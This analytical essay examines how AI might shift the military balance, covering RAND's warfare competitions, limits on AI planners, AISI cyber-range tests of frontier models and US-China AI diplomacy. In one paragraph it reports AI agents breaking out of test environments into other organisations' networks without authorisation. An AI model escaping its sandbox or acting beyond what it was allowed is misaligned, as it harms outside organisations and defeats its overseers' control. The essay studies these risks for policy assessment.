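The chronometer is a fair example of a navigational aid with large military effects, but the word "soon" is hard to defend. European fleets threatened distant states long before it existed. The Portuguese took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and John Harrison's successful timekeeper had its first sea trial in 1761. An early copy cost about £500, navigators had a cheaper method based on the Moon and printed tables, and the Royal Navy did not routinely issue chronometers until about 1825. When British forces attacked China in 1839, steamships that could go up rivers against wind and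 current probably mattered more than chronometers. Navies also had their own reasons to want the invention. Parliament offered its longitude prize in 1714, seven years after a British fleet ran onto rocks off the Isles of Scilly.

The chronometer took some 60 years to spread and was one of several inventions that extended European power, so it supports the case for slow change better than Pruet and colleagues' wording does. However, it differs from AI on both of Horowitz's factors. It was expensive but required little reorganisation, while AI software is cheap to copy and may require a great deal. A chronometer also couldn't teach its user or help design a better chronometer.

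### Four competitions within a war

Analysts can infer little from economic strength about how two forces would fight. Burdette and six colleagues at RAND therefore divide warfare into four "building block" competitions and ask how AI might affect each. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises their reasoning.

AI can help both sides in the competition between hiding and finding. It can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts, which helps the finder, but it can also run deceptions. RAND imagines "fog of war machines" that direct swarms of decoys, send fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. It concludes that the fog of war will remain and may get thicker. Edward Geist, whom Fearon cited on the same question, co-wrote the RAND report, so the two opinions are not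 independent.

How well decoys work depends on how accurately the finder can tell them from real targets. If 50 real missile launchers are hidden among 450 decoys, a finder that is 90% accurate will pick out 45 launchers and 45 decoys, and waste half its missiles. At 99% accuracy, it will pick out about 50 launchers and only four or five decoys. The hider cannot test its decoys against the enemy's latest software, and may not learn that they have stopped working until it is attacked.

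The RAND report concludes that AI favors mass over precision or, in RAND's terms, quantity over quality. AI lets cheap drones hit targets with an accuracy that once required expensive missiles, and removing the pilot removes the need for life support and years of flight training. RAND's argument uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. For example, 300 fighters that are each nine times as effective as a cheap drone have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. In this model they lose to 950 drones, which have a strength of 950², or 902,500.

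RAND estimates that a drone resembling the American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about 1/4.7 as much as China's crewed J-20 fighter. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as the 300 fighters.

This result depends heavily on the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy. If aircraft meet one at a time, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and it would take more than 2,700 drones to win, at almost twice the cost of the fighters. Jamming that stops the drones from working together would bring a battle closer to these one-at-a-time fights. AI could also favour quality by improving the expensive aircraft, or by helping defenders shoot down drones cheaply. RAND takes the nine-to-one ratio from Germany's first jet fighter, the Me 262, against the American Mustang. It thinks this is about as large an advantage as anyone could have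 over a capable opponent, but one aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a limit on what AI could do.

AI could also centralize or decentralize command. A headquarters that can process reports from every unit might try to direct all of them, whereas autonomous units might need no headquarters at all. RAND expects armed forces to avoid both extremes and keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local commanders decide how to achieve it. It argues that commanders are short of information, not thinking power, because front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. Daniels (2026) strengthens this argument in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, which advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. If connections were better than that, I would expect many leaders to take more control, regardless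 of doctrine.

AI can speed up the search for software flaws, which helps cyber attackers because they need to find only one, while defenders have to protect everything. But RAND thinks AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers by writing software with far fewer flaws. It adds that an enemy who took over a defender's AI security monitor might gain access to the whole network.

The reduction in flaws would have to be very large to protect a system. If a system has 1,000 flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each one in a given year, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. Removing 900 of the flaws still leaves a 63% chance, and removing 990 leaves about 10%. Armed forces also keep old software for decades, so attackers may benefit from AI well before defenders do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects arguments on both sides,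 but its assessments of AI come largely from structured brainstorming, and it is still unclear whether AI will favor attackers or defenders.

Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Most of this advice is harder to follow than buying better equipment, because an air force that prizes its best aircraft would have to accept cheap ones that it expects to lose. According to ScienceBlog, they think the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best, even if the other has better algorithms.

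### The limits of a better planner

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, asks how much an army would gain from an AI that plans better and acts faster than any human staff. He expects real gains but few easy victories. His article comes from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs.

Weisiger first argues that unpredictability limits what even a perfect planner can achieve. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses at random, the planner will take the open road only half the time. His historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan was brilliant, but if French and British generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

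Modern firepower is the second limit. An army that masses its troops in one place risks having them destroyed, so both sides spread out and use cover. A defender can also arrange its forces in depth and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

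Different obstacles limit the advantage of speed. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the enemy's main target, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its equipment and could fight only as fast as factories resupplied it. Weisiger also suspects that an early military AGI would have blind spots an enemy could exploit. Even a decisive victory might not bring the political result the winner wanted, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

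Weisiger's argument about unpredictability depends on the defender's ability to hide. If the attacker's sensors show which road the defender has chosen, choosing it at random no longer helps. His argument therefore holds only if RAND is right about hiding and finding, at least on the battlefield.

A more general objection is that all these limits come from wars in which human staffs made the plans and human industries supplied the weapons. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls the American staff system a 200-year-old Napoleonic model and argues that AI can cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes. Pruet and colleagues write that the need for human researchers has always limited how fast science changes war. In their example, submarine-detection research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, and by 2040 navies have to adapt to a century's worth of progress.

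The objection most weakens Weisiger's point about countermeasures. Suppose one side needs three months to counter a new drone, while the other has automated so much of its design and production that it fields a new type every two weeks. By the time the first countermeasure arrives, the faster side has fielded about six newer types. Each advantage is temporary, as Weisiger says, but the slower side always faces a new one.

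Some of the other limits would remain. Hills would still block sensors, and factories would still need explosives and metal. AI would also help the defender, and Weisiger expects well-supplied defences to become even harder to break. A state would first have to let AI replace much of its staff and reorganise its industry, a kind of change that Horowitz's theory predicts most states will find difficult. CNAS (2026) expects AI to transform warfare over decades. That forecast seems reasonable while people still do most of the work, but past wars will be a much poorer guide if AI takes over most of it.

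### How ordinary changes add up to a surprise

A slow process can still shift the balance suddenly. RAND's *Disrupting Deterrence*, a 2022 study for the US Air Force, found that marginal improvements in capability are rarely if ever decisive when deterrence fails. RAND saw the greatest danger in several technologies working together, which it thought might happen over the next two decades.

One of two equal air forces might use AI for routine work. Better maintenance could raise the share of its aircraft that are fit to fly from 60% to 75%, faster planning could get 20% more of them into the air at once, and better targeting could make each 20% more effective. No single change would alarm a rival, and a published count of aircraft would still show the two sides as equal. But together the changes would put one and a half times as many aircraft in the air and, under the square law, make the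 force 2.7 times as strong as its opponent. It would win with nearly 80% of those aircraft left, or 44% if strength grew only in proportion to numbers.

Gradual progress can also cross a threshold. Pruet and colleagues describe traps in military planning, which are moves that look good until someone thinks far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only at the tenth step, a planner who improves from looking six steps ahead to nine gains no protection from it. A planner who looks ten steps ahead can avoid the trap and also set it for an enemy who still sees only nine.

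A change that affects the military balance may not look military. Before 1914, Germany depended on nitrates shipped from Chile for both fertiliser and explosives, and a British blockade could cut them off. In 1913 the chemical company BASF opened a plant that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Its main market was fertiliser, but an assessment of the military balance that year would have needed to include it, because Germany expanded the process once the war began and used it to make explosives. Without those explosives, Germany would have struggled to fight for four years.

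## What the evidence says about AI and the military balance

If AI could suddenly upset the military balance, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, attackers should be getting better at breaking into defended networks faster than defenders can repair them, and even a short lead in models should bring a large advantage. If Horowitz and Ding are right, such a lead matters less than how far armed forces have adopted the models. Whether AI causes the instability Mitre worries about depends on what governments do when they think a rival is ahead. There is plenty of public evidence on cyberattacks but very little on how armed forces use general-purpose models.

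### Can AI break into a defended network?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

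With ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so it was probably better.

Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten.

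AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models complete nearly all of them, so the test can now barely measure the leading models.

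These early simulations had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of discovery, an attacker who made no mistakes would finish unnoticed only 19% of the time.

AISI therefore spent five months building a much harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but on 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of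 42.6 hours and a cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable as a claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results. But the models might do worse against a real network. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to the attack. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models' own safeguards were also off.

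A military network would probably be harder to attack than Zero Energy in some ways, because staff would be watching it and its most sensitive parts might have no outside connection. It would probably be easier in others, because real organisations, including armed forces, build up old software, and Zero Energy had none. AISI considers a network without cloud services unusual for a business, but it is less unusual for an armed force with secrets to protect.

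The models also had a different task from a disarming strike. They had to gain control of a research department's computers, which would suit a spy, whereas a disarming strike has to disable weapons at a chosen moment and keep them disabled. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, far below the rate of about 99.9% per system that a strike on 100 systems would need. A tester would have to see roughly 3,000 successes in a row to be reasonably confident of 99.9%.

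OpenAI reached its own judgement before AISI announced these results. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, and in September the company gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

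Neither condition mentions an opponent who responds, so the rating is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a war. "Hardened" also seems to cover a wide range of targets. Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets.

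Defenders are using AI too. Two British pilot schemes have used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. This number is hard to judge without knowing how many flaws remain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has proposed a "Cyber Shield" of AI agents, some to look for weaknesses and others to defend systems in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks whether anyone will act on what such agents find. Rik Ferguson of Forescout warns that a wrong automatic response can do as much damage as an attack, particularly in critical systems.

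So far, the known attacks have been disruptive but not militarily decisive. AI-assisted attackers recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, and Engadget reports that the Department for Work and Pensions lost some of its online services for days. Losing a benefits website for that long is serious, but it would not prevent a state from fighting a war.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Testers could examine this by running the same model against three networks, one unmonitored, one defended by a human security team, and one defended by a team with a comparable model, and recording how soon each team noticed the attack and how long essential services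 stayed down. If the team with AI still lost services for days, the case that a cyber strike could be decisive would be much stronger. If it restored them within hours, an attacker would have only a brief opening.

### How large is a lead, and how long does it last?

Zero Energy imitated a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it resembled an AI laboratory more than a missile base. The result therefore supports the claim that a rival could steal a leading model more strongly than the claim that a rival could carry out a disarming strike.

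In July 2026, AISI compared leading open-weight models with leading closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight models were about four months behind on short cyber tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI gives the second figure less weight because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI found a gap of six to ten months.

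A lead that has shrunk in months has not necessarily shrunk in ability, because the leaders are now improving faster. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every 8 months, a lead of 6 to 10 months means managing tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of 4 to 7 months means managing tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On these rough figures, the followers are no closer in ability.

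Models can also go within a few months from never solving a task to solving it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in the July comparison but never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved it in every completed run. A state four months behind could have had a model that always failed the task while its rival had one that always solved it, which supports the view that a short lead can matter. But if the lag stayed the same, the disadvantage would end after four months. AISI warns that the July estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

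The comparison is only an indirect measure of the gap between the United States and China. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. But both Chinese and American companies may have better models that they have not released. AISI also didn't tune its tests for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

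Computing power could make a lead last longer than the models suggest. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress in 2026 that the United States and its allies still lead in designing and making chips. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, he adds that export controls are slowing China down, although it has narrowed the gap by using older equipment, though less efficiently, and by exploiting loopholes.

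For cyberattacks, though, chips probably matter more for building the next model than for using the current one. At $168 a run, an attacker could use GPT-6.2 Astra against 1,000 networks like Zero Energy for $168,000, which almost any state could afford. Running thousands of agents for months on weapons research would take far more computing power.

Even a precise measure of the gap between American and Chinese models would not measure the military gap, which also depends on how quickly each country's armed forces put new models to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models are six months ahead, but the American armed forces take 24 months to bring a new model into routine use and China's take 15. China would have an equivalent model in month 6 and field it in month 21, three months before American forces fielded theirs in month 24. American forces could also be the faster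 adopters, and no public source gives either country's delay.

Governments could narrow the uncertainty by testing the best available models from both countries on the same private tasks every few months, with the same budget for each. They would also need to know which versions each armed force uses. An open-weight model from last year that runs on a ship with no internet connection may be more useful to a navy than a better model on a company's servers.

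### What armed forces do with general-purpose models

Adams judges that AI "almost certainly will be the most influential technology for future warfare", because it could improve everything from command and electronic warfare to logistics and equipment design. He expects the character of warfare to change significantly over the next 20 years. Such a broad change over decades is close to what Horowitz and Ding would predict.

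He is much less definite about what rivals are doing now. The Chinese armed forces are "striving to integrate" advanced technologies, and Russia is using its war in Ukraine "to explore" military AI. These phrases describe aims and experiments. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that American intelligence agencies treat AI as part of nearly every threat, but the agencies don't publish how many units use it or for what purpose.

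The public record also mixes very different kinds of software under the label "AI", such as software that recognises tanks for drones and language models that draft battle plans. Progress in one is poor evidence of progress in the other.

| Use | Kind of AI | What the source reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon intelligence analysis | Older software at first, from before today's language models | In use since 2017 (Defense One) |
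| Russian drones in Ukraine | Software for navigation and detecting targets | In limited use since 2023 (Adams) |
| Russian cyber operations | Language models and other generative AI | In use; will probably help to automate attacks on American networks (Adams) |
| North Korean phishing, fake CVs and job interviews | Probably language models and voice software | In use (Adams) |
| Targeting and decisions in recent conflicts | Not specified | In use (Defense One) |
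| Chinese military modernisation | Not specified | An aim, with no figures for use (Adams) |

The clearest cases of hostile states using language models are in hacking and fraud. When officials discuss AI in battle, they either describe older kinds of software or do not say which kind they mean. When the intelligence agencies write that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts, they could mean a program that picks vehicles out of satellite images, a chatbot that summarises reports, or both.

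In a January 2026 strategy memo, US Defense Secretary Hegseth told the armed forces to aim to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. If they manage it, one part of the fielding delay would almost disappear. But officers might still need years to learn when to trust a model, which is the organisational problem in Horowitz's theory.

China may face a similar difficulty. Adams estimates that it spent between $325 billion and $400 billion on defence in 2025, so money is probably not the main obstacle. But in October 2025 it announced the removal of nine military leaders, and Adams thinks Xi Jinping sees corruption as the greatest threat to the party's control of the armed forces. Officers who fear for their careers may be reluctant to use a new system whose output could contradict their superiors. This is a guess based on how such organisations tend to behave. A leader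 who distrusts his generals might also welcome a system that gives him information directly.

Russia has adapted faster in one area, creating a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025. It still captured only about 4,000 square kilometres that year, less than 1% of Ukraine, and suffered nearly 400,000 casualties. Software that helps drones find targets has evidently not produced a breakthrough, which fits Weisiger's argument about well-prepared defences. This evidence is weak, though, because the AI was limited and both sides were using drones.

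The war with Iran also shows how a weaker side can limit its losses. Before the war, Iran named successors for its commanders and spread authority more widely, which Adams says partly offset the effect of strikes on its leaders. However much AI helped the coalition choose targets, Iran could still respond by attacking and threatening shipping, which closed the Strait of Hormuz.

Adams also judges that open-source AI tools for biology released since 2024 improve adversaries' chemical and biological capabilities, which may have civilian or military uses. The intelligence agencies' annual assessment did not include this judgement. Adams gives no example of a weapons programme using such a tool.

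Armed forces could measure how much language models help by running trials similar to the uplift trials in biology, randomly assigning headquarters staffs to plan the same battle with or without a model against an opposing team that knows about the model. If staffs without a model won half the time, the exercise would need about 170 staffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among staffs with one. No armed force is likely to spare that many. Measuring planning time and casualties instead of wins would require fewer staffs, but shorter planning time does not necessarily mean a better plan.

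### Do governments act as if a lead matters?

Many of the American government's recent decisions make more sense if it believes that a lead in AI matters. In his January memo, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that he asked OpenAI and Anthropic the same month not to give their newest models to British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Britain has since regained early access.

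China is also acting as if the technology is too important to leave to foreign suppliers. According to Adams, China promised in 2025 to take "extraordinary measures" to become independent in critical technologies, including semiconductors.

But the two governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and China to "AI". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superhuman systems. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said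 the dialogue would meet by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China aimed to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to prevent misunderstandings. Ten days later, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute would count as "involved" in the decision.

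The incident channel may be more useful. In 2026, AI agents from several American companies broke out of test environments and into other organisations' networks, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. If an agent broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers could reasonably mistake it for an American attack. A quick warning through the channel might prevent a dangerous response, although a state that did intend an attack could send the same warning.

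On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs among the pressures on a fragile détente. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says progress is easier on agricultural trade than on AI or chip controls.

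Both governments think AI matters, but none of this shows that they expect it to disarm a rival. Restricting chips is much less risky than bombing data centres, and there are other reasons to do it. The administration was under pressure to close loopholes when it issued the November rule. The British testing episode could reflect concern about leaks as much as strategic advantage.

Evidence would be stronger if a government made a large sacrifice because it expected the military balance to change. For example, it would be hard to explain as ordinary trade policy if a state put its forces on alert when a rival's model passed some threshold, or offered to let inspectors into its data centres in exchange for the same access. Analysts could also check whether export controls tighten after the measured gap narrows, but they would need to define tightening beforehand, because there is nearly always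 a new chip rule they could cite.

### What a net assessment could track

An analyst applying Marshall's approach to AI might choose one contingency, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and track a few indicators over several years.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Would favour sudden change | Would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on defended networks | The same targets every few months, with defenders who also have AI | Essential systems stay down for days | Defenders restore them within hours |
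| Repair time | Time from finding a flaw to fixing it on military systems | Stays at months while attackers speed up | Falls as fast as attackers improve |
| Model gap | Both countries' best models on the same private tasks | Grows with each release | Stays small as followers copy leaders |
| Fielding delay | Time from a model's release to routine use by units | Falls to weeks on one side only | Stays at years on both sides |
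| Effect on planning | Exercises with and without a model, against an opponent who adapts | A large gain survives the opponent's changes | Most of the gain disappears |
| State behaviour | Dated decisions on alerts, access, budgets and chips | A state risks war to deny a rival AI | States rely on trade measures and talks |

Analysts should watch for several indicators changing at once, because the indicators matter more in combination than alone. For example, a growing gap between the two sides' best models matters little if neither side can deploy its best model, but much more if the leading side also gets new models to its cyber units within weeks.

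No public assessment measures how far AI has shifted the military balance, partly because the necessary data are secret. Outsiders can test commercial models but not the versions that armed forces have adapted, and no armed force publishes how quickly it repairs its networks. The available data also cover American AI better than Chinese AI. AISI can test American models before release, but nobody outside China can say what AI the Chinese armed forces are using.

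The models also change faster than the assessments. If the length of cyber tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about sixfold between one annual threat assessment and the next. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which stopped being a useful test of the leading models the first time AISI used it. Analysts can compare results across years only if some tests remain hard enough to be useful.

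Even with good data, AI's effect on a war would be hard to measure. Suppose analysts played the Taiwan blockade 100 times with last year's AI and 100 times with this year's, and the attacker won 40 games with the older AI and 46 with the newer. The 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 20. A computer could play it a million times, which would remove nearly all the random error but not the doubts about how its programmers represented morale, secrecy and the enemy's response.

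Adams comes closest to a public judgement on a specific conflict, a Chinese campaign to take Taiwan. He judges that China's leaders think their forces are becoming more capable of such a campaign but are unsure they could seize the island while countering American involvement. He also judges that the risks and losses from forcing unification probably still outweigh the benefits. He does not mention AI. If he or his successor changed this assessment, analysts would want to know whether AI was one of the reasons, because China's leaders might act on their confidence in AI even if it was unjustified.
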